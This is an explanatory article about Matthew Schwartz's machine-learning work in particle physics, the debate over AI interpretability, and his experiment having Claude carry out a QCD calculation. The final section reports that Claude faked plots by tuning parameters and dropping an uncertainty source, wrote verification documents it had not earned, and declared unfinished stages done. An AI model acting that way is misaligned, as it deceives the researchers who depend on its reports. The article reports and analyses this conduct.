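# Matthew D. Schwartz on AI surpassing human physicists and on interpretability in science

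## Who is Matthew Schwartz, and how has he used machine learning in physics?

Matthew D. Schwartz is a theoretical particle physicist and professor at Harvard University. He works on quantum field theory, the mathematical framework physicists use to describe particles and their interactions, and wrote a graduate textbook on it, *Quantum Field Theory and the Standard Model*. He has applied modern machine learning to physics since 2016. He believes that AI will outdo human physicists and that scientists should not expect to understand how it reasons.

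Schwartz is also a principal investigator (a senior researcher who leads projects) at the NSF Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI), which the US National Science Foundation launched in 2020. MIT leads the institute, with Harvard, Northeastern and Tufts as partners, and the MIT physicist Jesse Thaler was its founding director. Its members apply AI to physics and use ideas from physics to improve AI.

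### How a jet becomes a picture

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, smashes protons together at close to the speed of light. Protons contain quarks, which gluons bind together through the strong force. Quantum chromodynamics (QCD) is the theory of that force. Detectors never record a lone quark or gluon. A quark that flies out of a collision radiates gluons, which split and radiate in turn, and together they condense into ordinary particles such as pions. These reach the detector as a narrow spray of tens to hundreds of particles, called a jet. Much of the analysis at the LHC involves working out what kind of particle started a given jet.

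That is a sorting problem, which neural networks handle well. A neural network is a mathematical function built in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, explain training with a small example, telling electrons from protons by the energy they leave in a detector. A simulator produces events with known labels. A "loss" measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels, and the training program repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The trained network gives each new event a score, and the physicist picks a cutoff. A stricter cutoff lets in less background but discards more real signal, so a fair comparison of two methods fixes one of these error rates and compares the other.

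In *Jet-Images* (2014), Cogan, Kagan and colleagues treated a jet as a picture, an idea they borrowed from face recognition. Luke de Oliveira, Michael Kagan, Lester Mackey, Benjamin Nachman and Ariel Schwartzman then used deep networks (networks with several layers) in *Jet-Images – Deep Learning Edition* (2015). Ariel Schwartzman is a different physicist from Matthew Schwartz, who had no part in either paper. Schwartz dates his own first modern machine-learning paper to 2016.

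The detector is roughly a cylinder around the beam, so it unrolls into a flat grid. Each cell becomes a pixel whose brightness depends on the energy that landed there, measured across the beam direction. De Oliveira and colleagues used 25 × 25 pixels. They shifted, rotated and, if needed, flipped each picture so that the most energetic clump was in the middle, the second clump was directly below it, and the brighter half was on the right. They then fed the pictures to networks of several designs, including a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights called filters across an image to detect the same patterns everywhere.

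The networks had to spot jets from W bosons, heavy particles that decay into two quarks and so tend to leave two bright cores. After training on 8 million simulated jets, they beat the quantities that physicists had designed for the job, whether those were used singly or in pairs. But giving the sorting procedure the jet's mass as an extra input noticeably improved the result, so the networks had not fully captured the mass, which any particle physicist would have computed first.

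### Quark jets and gluon jets

Schwartz's 2016 paper was about a harder sorting problem, distinguishing light-quark jets from gluon jets. Theory predicts that gluons radiate about twice as much as quarks (the ratio is 9/4), so their jets are wider and contain more particles, but individual jets vary so much that the two populations overlap heavily. The distinction matters because many hypothetical new particles would produce mostly quark jets against a background of mostly gluon jets.

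In *Deep learning in color* (2016), Komiske, Metodiev and Schwartz wanted to know how well a network could do with almost no physics built in. They suspected that earlier methods, which combined quantities physicists had invented, were limited by those physicists' imagination. So they centred each 33 × 33 picture of a jet but skipped the steps that rely on knowing what the jet should look like, such as rotating it. They also gave each picture three channels, like the red, green and blue of a digital photograph: the momentum of charged particles, the momentum of neutral particles, and the number of charged particles in each pixel. For each energy range they simulated 100,000 quark jets and 100,000 gluon jets, and kept a tenth for testing.

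The table shows the percentage of gluon jets mistaken for quark jets when the cutoff keeps half of the quark jets, so lower is better. Pythia and Herwig are two standard programs for simulating collisions. The third row shows results for a boosted decision tree, an older machine-learning method, that combines five quantities designed by physicists.

| Method | 1000 GeV, Pythia | 1000 GeV, Herwig | 200 GeV, Pythia | 200 GeV, Herwig |
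|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, three channels | 3.4 | 18.6 | 4.6 | 16.5 |
| Network, one channel | 4.0 | 22.2 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Five designed quantities combined | 5.2 | 21.0 | 5.2 | 16.4 |
| Charged-particle count alone | 5.7 | 20.4 | 7.4 | 20.4 |

The colour network lets through about a third fewer gluon jets than the physicists' quantities combined when tested on high-energy jets simulated with Pythia, but it has no advantage on lower-energy jets simulated with Herwig. The choice of simulator affects the results far more than the choice of method. With the same network design, the share of gluon jets let through ranges from 3.4% to 18.6% depending on the simulator. Earlier studies of real collisions had found that real jets fall somewhere between the two programs' predictions.

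Komiske and colleagues found that a network trained on Pythia jets sorted Herwig jets about as well as a network trained on Herwig jets. They took this as a hint that the network was responding to real differences between quarks and gluons, which both programs simulate to different degrees, rather than to quirks of one program. They still advised against using the networks on real data until the simulations improved.

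### Cleaning up pileup

The next project used a network to repair a picture instead of labelling it. The LHC collides protons in bunches of about a hundred billion, so many pairs of protons collide each time two bunches cross. Usually at most one of those collisions is interesting. The rest spray low-energy debris over the detector. Physicists call this debris pileup, and it contaminates nearly every measurement.

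Charged pileup particles are easy to remove because they leave tracks that point back to the collision they came from. Neutral particles leave no tracks, so they are harder to sort. In *Pileup Mitigation with Machine Learning (PUMML)*, Komiske, Metodiev and colleagues (2017) gave a convolutional network three images of each jet, showing charged particles from the collision of interest, charged particles from pileup, and all neutral particles. The network had to produce a fourth image showing only the neutral particles from the collision of interest. They trained it on simulated jets overlaid with an average of 140 pileup collisions, for which the right answer is known. The network had only 4,711 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

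They scored each method by how closely the cleaned-up jets matched the true ones. For the jet's mass, the correlation with the truth was 65.5% with no cleaning. The two established methods, SoftKiller and PUPPI, raised it to 91.3% and 94.0%, and PUMML raised it to 97.4%. PUMML improved measurements of the jet's finer structure more than its overall momentum, for which SoftKiller already reached 99.4% and PUMML reached 99.7%.

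Then they tried to find out what the network was doing. The full version defeated them, so they trained a stripped-down one with a single filter and read off its weights. It amounted to one line of arithmetic:

$$p_{\text{neutral, wanted}} = p_{\text{neutral, total}} - \beta \, p_{\text{charged, pileup}}$$

The formula multiplies the amount of charged debris nearby by a constant $\beta$ and subtracts the result from the neutral energy. This makes physical sense because pileup is a sum of many independent collisions, so its mix of charged and neutral particles is fairly steady, and one predicts the other. Physicists had already published a method of exactly this form, called Linear Cleansing. The one-filter network reached a correlation of 90.4% for the jet mass. The remaining seven points, the new part of the network's skill, came from further correlations that Komiske and colleagues could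 not disentangle by looking at the full network's filters.

All of this was done in simulation, without a realistic model of the detector. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) rates PUMML less highly than its inventors did, saying it matches the rule-based methods at removing neutral pileup. *Pile-Up Mitigation using Attention* (2021) reports the first machine-learning method to beat PUPPI on whole events with a realistic detector simulation. That method used a transformer, a type of network explained below. *PileUp Mitigation at the HL-LHC Using Attention for Event-Wide Context* (2025) describes another transformer, which its developers plan to build into the software of ATLAS, one of the LHC's two largest experiments.

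### The case for raw data

A detector at the LHC has about a hundred million electronic readout channels, which produce data nobody can picture, so physicists traditionally reduce each event to one number with a clear meaning. In the classic example, they add up the energies and momenta of four outgoing particles in the right way, and the result clusters at 125 GeV, the mass of the Higgs boson. But only about one proton collision in ten trillion yields such a clean event. In *Modern Machine Learning and Particle Physics*, Schwartz (2021) points out that if physicists stop requiring the number to have a clear meaning, they can look for whichever function of the raw data best separates signal from background. A neural network can approximate that function because simulators supply as many labelled examples as anyone wants.

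His main evidence comes from identifying jets from bottom quarks, a task for which the experiments had used machine learning for decades. In the older approach, physicists measured well-understood features, such as how far from the collision a particle seemed to decay, and fed them into a small network. When set to keep half of the bottom quarks, that network might also let through one in 1,000 of the other quarks. A larger network given all the measured tracks let through as few as one in 2,000. He makes the same comparison for top quarks, with similar results.

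A factor of two is a lot in collider physics, and it came from ATLAS's own performance estimates rather than from a toy problem. But Schwartz went too far for 2021 when he wrote that machine learning had "already made traditional collider physics obsolete". Karagiorgi, Kasieczka and colleagues (2021) surveyed the field in *Machine Learning in the Search for New Fundamental Physics* and found that experiments were adopting the new methods for reconstructing particles, but had not yet widely deployed them for recording data or for final analysis. Schwartz himself named one of the obstacles. Large networks exploit subtle correlations in simulated data, and the people who built the simulators never had a reason to get all of those right, so it is hard to say how far to trust a network's output on real collisions.

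Machine learning has since become a central tool across particle physics, according to *The Living Guide of Machine Learning for Particle Physics* (Krause, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026). The group had kept a near-complete bibliography of the subject since 2020 but gave up in 2026, after more than 4,000 papers. The work they describe now includes AI agents and large general-purpose models trained on collider data.

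### From pictures to equations

Sorting jets helps experimenters. In 2022, Schwartz turned to using machine learning for algebra, which takes up most of a theorist's day. A nearly right answer is worthless in this work because a formula has to be exactly correct.

To predict the outcome of a collision, theorists evaluate Feynman integrals, and the answers often come out as long sums of functions called polylogarithms. The simplest one beyond the ordinary logarithm is the dilogarithm:

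$$\text{Li}_2(x) = -\int_0^x \frac{\ln(1-t)}{t}\,dt$$

Dilogarithms obey identities, and the identities can make a long sum collapse. One of them, reflection, turns two dilogarithms into none:

$$\text{Li}_2(1-x) + \text{Li}_2(x) = \frac{\pi^2}{6} - \ln(1-x)\,\ln(x)$$

It is easy to check. The derivatives of the two sides agree, and as $x$ goes to 0 both sides go to $\pi^2/6$. Anyone who sees those two terms side by side can apply the rule. The trouble is that they rarely turn up side by side. Take an expression from the training set of Dersy, Schwartz and Zhang (2022), in *Simplifying Polylogarithms with Machine Learning*:

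$$\tfrac{5}{2}\,\text{Li}_2\!\left(\tfrac{1}{x^2}\right) - 5\,\text{Li}_2(1-x) - 5\,\text{Li}_2\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{x}\right)$$

No two terms match. A second identity, duplication, is $\text{Li}_2(y) = -\text{Li}_2(-y) + \tfrac12 \text{Li}_2(y^2)$. Applying it to the last term makes the expression longer, because it replaces one dilogarithm with two, but one of the new terms cancels the first term of the expression, leaving $5\,\text{Li}_2(1/x) - 5\,\text{Li}_2(1-x)$. A third identity, inversion, turns $\text{Li}_2(1/x)$ into $-\text{Li}_2(x)$ plus logarithms. The expression is now $-5\,[\text{Li}_2(x) + \text{Li}_2(1-x)]$ plus logarithms, and reflection removes the remaining dilogarithms. Dersy and colleagues compare the first step to a sacrifice in chess. Real calculations can contain around a thousand dilogarithms, and nobody knows in advance which of these lengthening steps will lead to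 a simpler result.

Their first attempt treated simplification as a game like chess. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries moves and receives a reward for good results. The moves were the three identities, plus one that brings the next term to the front, and the network earned a reward whenever the number of dilogarithms reached a new low. They tested this approach on 1,500 expressions that all reduce to zero, apart from logarithms. Random moves solved 13% of them, and the best network solved 89% when it could pursue three sequences of moves at once. A conventional search program solved 91%, but it examined about 39 positions per solved problem, compared with the network's 20.

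The second attempt used a transformer, a network that maps one sequence of symbols to another. In its key step, called "attention", the network combines information about each symbol with information from every other symbol, using weights it computes for each pair, so distant parts of a formula can affect each other directly. Large language models (LLMs) such as Claude are very large transformers trained on enormous amounts of text. Dersy and colleagues built a small one. They took simple expressions, scrambled them with identities, and trained the network on 2.5 million pairs to translate the scrambled form back into the simple one. Training took eight hours on a single graphics processor. On 5,000 new examples, not all of which reduced to zero, the network gave a correct simple form 91% of the time.

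The more useful version worked through an intermediate language called the symbol, which records only the logarithms that make up a function, in order, joined by the sign ⊗. The symbol of $\text{Li}_2(x)$ is $-(1-x)\otimes x$, and that of $\text{Li}_2(1-x)$ is $-x\otimes(1-x)$. Their sum is minus the symbol of $\ln(x)\ln(1-x)$. This step needs no ingenuity and recovers the reflection identity except for the $\pi^2/6$, which is lost because the symbol drops constants. Simplifying a symbol takes little more than the product rule for logarithms. The hard part is converting a symbol back into a function, for which no general algorithm exists.

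The transformer's first guess was right for 82% of dilogarithm problems, and one of its five best guesses was right for 91%. A conventional algorithm that the physicists wrote solved 59%. For the next two levels of polylogarithm, where they had no conventional algorithm, one of the transformer's five best guesses was right for 88% and 89% of problems. But all of these problems involved functions of a single variable with small whole-number coefficients, which are much simpler than the hardest expressions that Feynman integrals produce.

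The reinforcement-learning network produces a list of moves that a person can follow, while the transformer produces an answer with no derivation. The missing derivation hardly matters here, because it is routine to compute the symbol of the proposed answer and compare it with the original, and a wrong guess wastes only time. Schwartz's later argument that physicists can live without understanding their machines is easiest to accept when answers are this easy to check.

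Long expressions remained a problem, which Schwartz addressed with Clifford Cheung and Aurélien Dersy in *Learning the Simplicity of Scattering Amplitudes* (2024). Physicists use scattering amplitudes to compute the probabilities of collision outcomes, and these expressions too can fill pages before someone finds the short form. The three physicists simplified them in stages instead of training a bigger network to process the whole formula at once. They used contrastive learning, a technique that places similar items close together in an abstract space, and counted two terms as similar if they appear in the same identity. This groups terms that might combine, much as a person would look for related terms before doing the algebra.

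Each of these networks did one job, and physicists first had to build a training set for it. By the end of 2025, Schwartz was giving Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose LLM, written instructions to carry out an entire research calculation.

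## Does he think scientists need to understand how AI reaches its results?

Schwartz thinks scientists do not need to, and that they soon will not be able to. He argued this in a two-page comment in *Nature Reviews Physics*, *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022). Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how an AI system reaches its results.

Schwartz says that even when an AI's predictions pass every test, scientists hesitate to trust it until someone explains its success in simple terms. He attributes this to anthropocentric bias, the habit of treating the human point of view as special. He expects AI to be humbling about human reasoning, just as it was humbling to learn from astronomy that the Earth is not at the centre of the Solar System and from geology that it is far older than six thousand years.

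Schwartz holds that a trained network represents data in a qualitatively different way from a person. Physicists can extract a few simple quantities from the network, but it always performs better than those quantities alone, and that extra performance is why it was worth using. He expects the gap to widen as networks grow, and compares their parameter counts with the number of synapses in animal brains.

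He also doesn't expect machines to share human ways of simplifying. Physicists prize symmetry, but electric and magnetic fields behaved no differently before anyone knew about relativity. He thinks symmetry matters because it lets people break a theory into blocks small enough to master. Good notation, such as Feynman diagrams, helps similarly. A network may need neither, and may use concepts more powerful than symmetry that no person could grasp.

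The comparison with astronomy is weaker than it looks. Copernicus corrected a false belief about where the Earth is, but wanting an explanation that people can follow is an aim, which can be impractical but not false. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claims about networks, which physicists can test.

### The top-quark example

Schwartz's example is the top quark, the heaviest known quark. At the LHC a top often moves so fast that its decay products merge into a single jet, and there can be 10,000 ordinary jets for every top jet. A top decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, and the W usually decays into two lighter quarks, so the jet tends to have three clumps of energy. The traditional way to pick out top jets is to check for three clumps, a total mass that matches the top's, and signs of the W. Schwartz helped invent this method in a 2008 paper with David Kaplan, Keith Rehermann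 and Brock Tweedie.

A network starts with none of this knowledge. It receives the momenta of the jet's particles (up to 600 numbers in one design) or a picture of the jet, and learns from labelled simulations. In his 2021 review, Schwartz compared the two approaches by dividing the fraction of tops kept by the square root of the fraction of background kept. This ratio is roughly how much a method strengthens the statistical evidence for a signal. If a method keeps the same number of tops but lets through a quarter as much background, its score doubles. The networks clearly scored higher than the traditional methods.

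One result from the same comparison fits less well with the essay. A network that arranged the particles in a branching tree, like a sequence of decays, did about as well with 34,000 parameters as an image network did with 1.5 million. Schwartz wrote at the time that this gave hope that "physical insight may not entirely be disposable". The tree works because jets look roughly alike at different magnifications, an approximate symmetry that simplifies the problem for people and, in this case at least, helped the machine too.

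Physicists can investigate why a network outperforms traditional methods by inspecting its internal numbers, fitting a formula to its output, or computing Shapley values, which divide the credit for a decision among the inputs. Schwartz thinks the people who do this hope that familiar quantities, such as evidence for a W boson, would match the network if they were combined better. He says this "largely misses the point".

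### Translating a network into formulas

Two years before the essay, Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson tested that hope in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space* (2020), using jets from W bosons, a simpler case than jets from top quarks. They scored classifiers by the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random signal jet above a random background jet. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores ½. A convolutional network trained on jet images scored 0.0027 higher than a classifier that combined six standard quantities, a small but statistically significant difference.

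To find out what the six quantities lacked, they collected pairs of jets, one signal and one background, that the two classifiers ranked in opposite orders. They then searched 7,545 formulas built from energies and angles for the one that agreed most often with the image network on the disputed pairs. The winner was:

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (z_i z_j z_k z_l)^2\, (\theta_{ij}\,\theta_{ik}\,\theta_{il}\,\theta_{jk})^{1/2}$$

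$z_i$ is the share of the jet's momentum in detector cell $i$, and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between cells $i$ and $j$. A term is zero unless $i$, $j$ and $k$ lie in three different directions, so the formula responds to energy outside the two clumps expected from a W. The squares give energetic cells more weight. Physicists had not considered this quantity. Adding it to the other six raised their AUC to 0.9528 and closed the gap.

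So Schwartz's "always" is too strong, because seven quantities that fit on a blackboard matched the network's overall score. But the two classifiers still ranked about 3% of pairs differently, so the image network was using some information that the formulas missed. Combining the seven quantities also took a second neural network. Physicists can read the new formula, but it is hard to calculate reliably from QCD because its value changes if one particle splits into two that travel in the same direction. The best formula without that defect came 5,531st in the search and did not close the gap with the image network.

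How much a translation loses depends on the problem. In Schwartz's own pileup work, the one-filter network that people could read fell seven points short of the full one. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) describes a case at the other extreme. Researchers trained a network on 30 years of observations of planets and moons, then used symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit, to extract what it had learned. They recovered Newton's law of gravitation and the correct masses. They had to build in several symmetries and other physical laws first, but a short formula could capture what the network had learned because a short law lay behind the data.

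Nobody knows how many undiscovered laws are short in this sense. Schwartz bases his prediction that the gap "will only increase with time" on the growth of networks, and he gives no measurements of the gap.

### A readable network of his own

In 2018 Schwartz had helped to build a network that people were meant to read. Andreassen, Feige and colleagues (2018), in *JUNIPR*, designed it to compute the probability that a given jet would turn up in the sample used for training. A standard algorithm first joins the jet's particles two by two into a tree. The network then follows the tree from the trunk outwards, and at each step $t$ one branch, the "mother", splits in two. For a jet of $n$ particles, the probability is a product:

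$$P(\text{jet}) = \left[\prod_{t=1}^{n-1} P_t(\text{continue})\; P_t(\text{mother})\; P_t(\text{split})\right] P_n(\text{end})$$

The factors give the probability that the tree continues, that this branch is the one to split, and that the energy and angles divide in this way. Each has a physical meaning, so a physicist can see which splittings made a jet likely or unlikely.

To sort jets, physicists train one copy on each type and compare the two probabilities. This worked poorly for quark and gluon jets, with an AUC of 0.697. In *Binary JUNIPR* (2019), the same four researchers raised the AUC to 0.899 by training the two copies jointly to tell the types apart. Two competing networks scored 0.891 and 0.880. On top jets, Binary JUNIPR scored 0.9810, compared with 0.9848 for a network called ParticleNet. The researchers concluded that "demanding interpretability does not lead to a loss in effectiveness".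 That overstates the result for top jets, where Binary JUNIPR misranked about a quarter more pairs than ParticleNet, although the researchers had not tuned it for that task.

For one easy top jet, the model gave a 99% probability of a top, and the tree showed that the two energetic splittings that make the three clumps counted most. That only confirmed what physicists knew. A more useful result came from training the model to distinguish gluon jets made by Pythia from those made by Herwig, the simulation programs whose disagreement had mattered more than the choice of method in Schwartz's 2016 work. A significant part of the difference lay in the energies and angles of the early splittings. This suggests that the programs differ in how they simulate radiation from quarks and gluons, as well as in how they turn quarks and gluons into ordinary particles.

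JUNIPR does not contradict the essay's narrow claim, because that claim is about quantities people extract from a finished network, whereas JUNIPR's readability comes from its design. Only its output is readable, since the network carries information between steps as a string of numbers with no obvious meaning. The explanation also depends on which algorithm builds the tree. With one algorithm, a jet's probability of $10^{-22}$ might factor as $10^{-5}\cdot10^{-6}\cdot10^{-8}\cdot10^{-3}$, and with another as $10^{-15}\cdot10^{-2}\cdot10^{-1}\cdot10^{-4}$, which would make a different splitting the unusual one.

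JUNIPR counts against the essay's broader pessimism, and so does Schwartz's 2021 review. By late 2022 he was arguing that human capacity to understand is limited, but in the review he had written, "I see no limit to our capacity to compartmentalize, simplify, and extrapolate." He saw three possible outcomes then: physicists might explain the networks in traditional terms, the explanation might be beyond human intelligence, or people might develop a new language for what the networks find. He thought the third was the most promising.

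### Should a machine be able to teach what it knows?

The essay appeared in the same issue as the article by Krenn and colleagues, who defend the opposite view. They imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment, and say scientists would still want to know how it does so. They consider AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, to be such an oracle. They take their definition of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who say scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without an exact calculation.

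Krenn and colleagues propose a test for machines. A teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student, and a referee questions each of them separately. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are better, the teacher has understood the theory. Krenn and colleagues also claim that a machine that truly understands something will be able to explain it, and that this "should always be possible", even for ideas far beyond what experts know today.

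Schwartz likens this to a saying often attributed to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, that you don't understand a scientific idea unless you can explain it to a child. He replies that a child and a Nobel laureate have the same mental capacity on the timescale of evolution, so the saying covers only the easy case, and the hard case is teaching a mind that perceives the world differently. He quotes Wittgenstein ("If a lion could talk, we would not understand him") and cites the philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay on what it is like to be a bat. He adds that nobody expects to teach calculus to a cat, and asks why a machine should be able to explain things to people.

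Neither side proves its case. Passing the test may show that a machine understands. Krenn and colleagues say they also believe that a machine that fails it does not understand, but that doesn't follow. Schwartz relies on analogies that fit badly. Nagel wrote about the bat's inner experience, but a theory of physics is more like the mechanism of echolocation, which people have worked out without sharing that experience. Language models, unlike lions, learn to talk from human books. In his own essay, Schwartz praises Minerva, a Google model that answered science questions and explained its answers in text and equations.

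The essay also conflates explaining the physics with explaining the machine. A mathematician can teach a theorem without knowing how her neurons found it, and an AI might likewise explain a new law clearly while its inner workings stay obscure. It might even teach people something it doesn't understand, a possibility that *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) leaves open. Krenn and colleagues give an example from quantum optics, where a program solved an open problem and people found in its solution a new interference effect that they could use elsewhere without a computer.

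Evidence from 2026 favours Krenn and colleagues so far. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that when physicists showed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra their own solutions to problems it had supposedly got wrong, it pointed out subtle errors in the solutions. The physicists could follow the corrections and accepted them. But these problems take an expert about a day, and Schwartz is talking about ideas no expert could reach. No result from today's AI can rule out his suggestion, made to an audience in 2026, that people may be unable to understand a theory of everything, much as cats will never understand chess (*Physics World*, 2026).

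### Golubeva's rebuttal

Anna Golubeva, an AI researcher who knew Schwartz through IAIFI, answered him in the institute's internal chat and then published her reply as *On interpretability in AI* (2022). She wrote that she "maximally" disagreed. Her main argument is that nobody can know when a model will go wrong without knowing what determines its output. Scientists must then either use the model only where they can check it against known answers, which is not enough for research, or take a risk that she considers unacceptable in science.

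She gives the example of a model that learned to classify X-rays from one laboratory and worked well there, but did badly on images from another. It had relied largely on markers that the first laboratory put at the edges of its images. After its developers fixed that, its performance still varied with image resolution, the imaging device, and the patient's age and ethnicity. More tests on the first laboratory's images would not have exposed the problem, because those images also had the markers.

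Golubeva's answer to why machines should explain themselves is "Because we build these machines." She thinks comparisons with lions and cats prove nothing, because AI is not an independently evolving organism. Engineers can make interpretability a goal, and some already do. She cites Chris Olah's "circuits" research, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks piece by piece. She sees no reason for defeatism even if future AI far surpasses people, since it will still be the product of human work.

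People can build a machine without understanding it. Engineers choose a neural network's design and training data, but nobody writes its weights by hand. Still, Schwartz's own work on JUNIPR shows that design choices can make a network much easier to interpret, which gives Golubeva's view some support.

Schwartz can answer her argument about failure only where a result is easy to check by other means. His polylogarithm results can be checked by computing the symbol, regardless of how the network found them. Jet sorting is closer to the X-rays, because the simulators are imperfect and real jets carry no labels. In 2021 he warned of "precarious failure modes" in tools that learn from collider data, because a very rare coincidence, such as a particle decay together with a cosmic ray, can look like a new particle. He doesn't return to the problem in the essay.

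### Insight, trust and safety

Golubeva and Schwartz are partly talking about different goals. Some people want interpretability for scientific insight, to learn what a machine has found out about nature. Others want it for trust, to judge whether a result is right, or for safety, to detect whether an AI is doing something its developers would not allow. Schwartz's essay is almost entirely about insight. He mentions trust in his opening lines, then treats the demand for explanations as a matter of human pride. He does not discuss safety.

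Many physicists would agree with Schwartz that trust need not depend on understanding. In *AI's black box problem* (2026), Malone quotes the Glasgow theorist David Sutherland, who considers reproducibility more important than interpretability. Admir Greljo of the University of Basel says people could check even a fully autonomous AI scientist by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions. Malone adds that such checks may require details of the model's design and training conditions, as well as its data and code.

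Mathematics already has a result that is easier to trust than to follow. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and that a computer checked some 17 million lines of proof code. In a later article, Huxiu reported that critics complained the manuscript was hard to read. The *New York Times* (2026) reports that some experts fear they will soon not understand what computers prove, just as modern mathematics would have bewildered Isaac Newton. But the comparison can also support Krenn and colleagues, since Newton could presumably have learned modern mathematics with a good teacher and enough time.

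Safety is harder to separate from interpretability. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test gives the same answers in that test as a model that always behaves well. People can't tell the two apart by checking those answers, but they might by looking inside the models. Golubeva could write in 2022 that AI models were not goal-seeking agents, but Kagan-Kans reports that by late 2026 the Texas physicist Andreas Karch was running AI agents around the clock. Schwartz's case for living without explanations in physics doesn't show that people can safely supervise such agents without them.

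Even within physics, his case is weakest where no independent check exists. One researcher says he has used GPT-6 Astra to develop a new approach to quantum gravity, according to Huxiu, but neither experiment nor proof-checking software can yet confirm it. Marcela Carena, who heads Canada's Perimeter Institute, told the *New York Times* that a theory can be perfectly consistent and still not describe nature. Until someone finds an experiment that could test the new approach, physicists have little to judge it by except its argument, which they have to understand.

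## What happened when he had Claude do research?

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Schwartz had Claude Opus 4.5 carry out a research calculation in QCD without editing any files himself. The project produced a paper he is proud of, but Claude faked plots and reported checks it had not done. Schwartz (2026) describes the project in *Vibe physics*, a guest essay that Anthropic published in March.

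Schwartz was partly reacting to "AI scientists", systems meant to take research from an idea to a finished paper on their own. He thought their successes looked forced, because the developers ran hundreds or thousands of trials and then defined the best one as interesting. He thought LLMs might have to go through graduate school first, so he picked the kind of project he gives a second-year student, a follow-up to earlier work with established methods and steps he could check.

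### A cliff at three quarters

When an electron and a positron annihilate, they can produce a quark and an antiquark, which turn into jets. The C-parameter is a single number that describes the shape of all this debris. For particles of negligible mass it is

$$C = 3\,\frac{\sum_{i<j} |p_i|\,|p_j| \sin^2\theta_{ij}}{\left(\sum_k |p_k|\right)^2}$$

where $|p_i|$ is the size of particle $i$'s momentum and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between particles $i$ and $j$. Two narrow back-to-back jets give 0, and debris spread evenly in all directions gives 1. Three particles with equal momenta $p$, flying apart at 120° like the arms of the Mercedes logo, make three pairs that each contribute $\tfrac34 p^2$. The denominator is $9p^2$, so $C = 3/4$. No other arrangement of three particles gives more.

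The simplest useful prediction includes only events with three particles, the quark, the antiquark and one gluon that they radiate, so it stops abruptly at 3/4. Two numbers describe the shape of a three-particle event. Near the Mercedes arrangement, C falls below 3/4 in proportion to the square of the distance from that arrangement. The area within that distance is also proportional to its square, so small intervals of C of equal width contain about the same share of events right up to 3/4, where the curve drops from a finite height to zero. Physicists call this edge a Sudakov shoulder, and Schwartz's essay describes it as a kink, although in the C-parameter it is a step.

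The next approximation adds events with four particles, which can have C above 3/4. Just above that edge, it contains terms such as $\ln^2(C - 3/4)$, which grow without limit as C approaches 3/4, though the actual rate is finite. Similar terms appear at every higher order. Theorists handle these terms with resummation, adding up the largest ones from all orders at once to get a smooth curve. The physicists Catani and Webber had done this for the very largest terms. Schwartz and two colleagues had later developed a more precise method for two related measures of shape, and Claude's job was to extend it to the C-parameter.

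### Text prompts only

Schwartz first asked each of the leading models for the whole paper in one prompt, and they all failed. He then made it a rule that he would only type instructions into Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude read and write files and run programs. He would not edit anything or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in work by OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini if he had got it with text prompts alone.

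The three models each drafted a plan, and Claude expanded the merged version into 102 tasks in seven stages. It wrote a file for each task and a summary for each stage, so that it could look up earlier results instead of keeping them all in its context. Schwartz still had to watch it. Claude announced that it was ready for the second stage after finishing only 7 of the 14 tasks in the first.

After three days, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft that looked finished, with equations that seemed right and plots in which theory matched simulation. Most of the work came after that draft. The whole project took 110 drafts, 36 million tokens (the word fragments that LLMs read and write) and more than 40 hours of computing on Schwartz's own machine.

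### What Claude got wrong

When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the mistakes that made them disagree. The worst case was an uncertainty band, the shaded region that shows how far a prediction could be off. He had asked for the standard version, which combines three sources of uncertainty. Claude dropped one as too large and then smoothed the curve, which made the plot look excellent.

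Claude also claimed to have verified things it had not. When asked to confirm that its formulas reproduced known lower-order results, it wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. Elsewhere it stated without derivation that faint radiation raises C in proportion to the radiation's energy. The increase is proportional to the square of the momentum out of the plane of the three jets.

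The most serious error was in the factorization formula, on which everything else depended. This formula splits the prediction near the shoulder into pieces that theorists can calculate separately: one for the three original particles, one for the jet around each of them, and one for the faint radiation in between. Claude had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. The result looked natural, and Schwartz missed the error at first. It took him hours to establish that the pieces for the jets were wrong. After he told Claude to derive a new jet piece from first principles, it corrected the formula and redid the calculations that depended on it.

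Schwartz caught these errors by reading every step, having Claude compare the draft with its own notes, and repeatedly asking it to look for mistakes, because it tended to stop after finding one. He also prescribed checks that are routine in the field, such as confirming that the answer doesn't depend on an arbitrary energy scale that the method introduces, and each check exposed bugs. Claude hadn't identified which checks to run, but it could do each in about five minutes, where a student might have taken two weeks.

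GPT and Gemini helped too. GPT solved the integral for the faint radiation after Claude got it wrong. When all three models agreed, the result was usually right, but Schwartz found a few places where they had all missed the same terms, so he still had to read the work himself.

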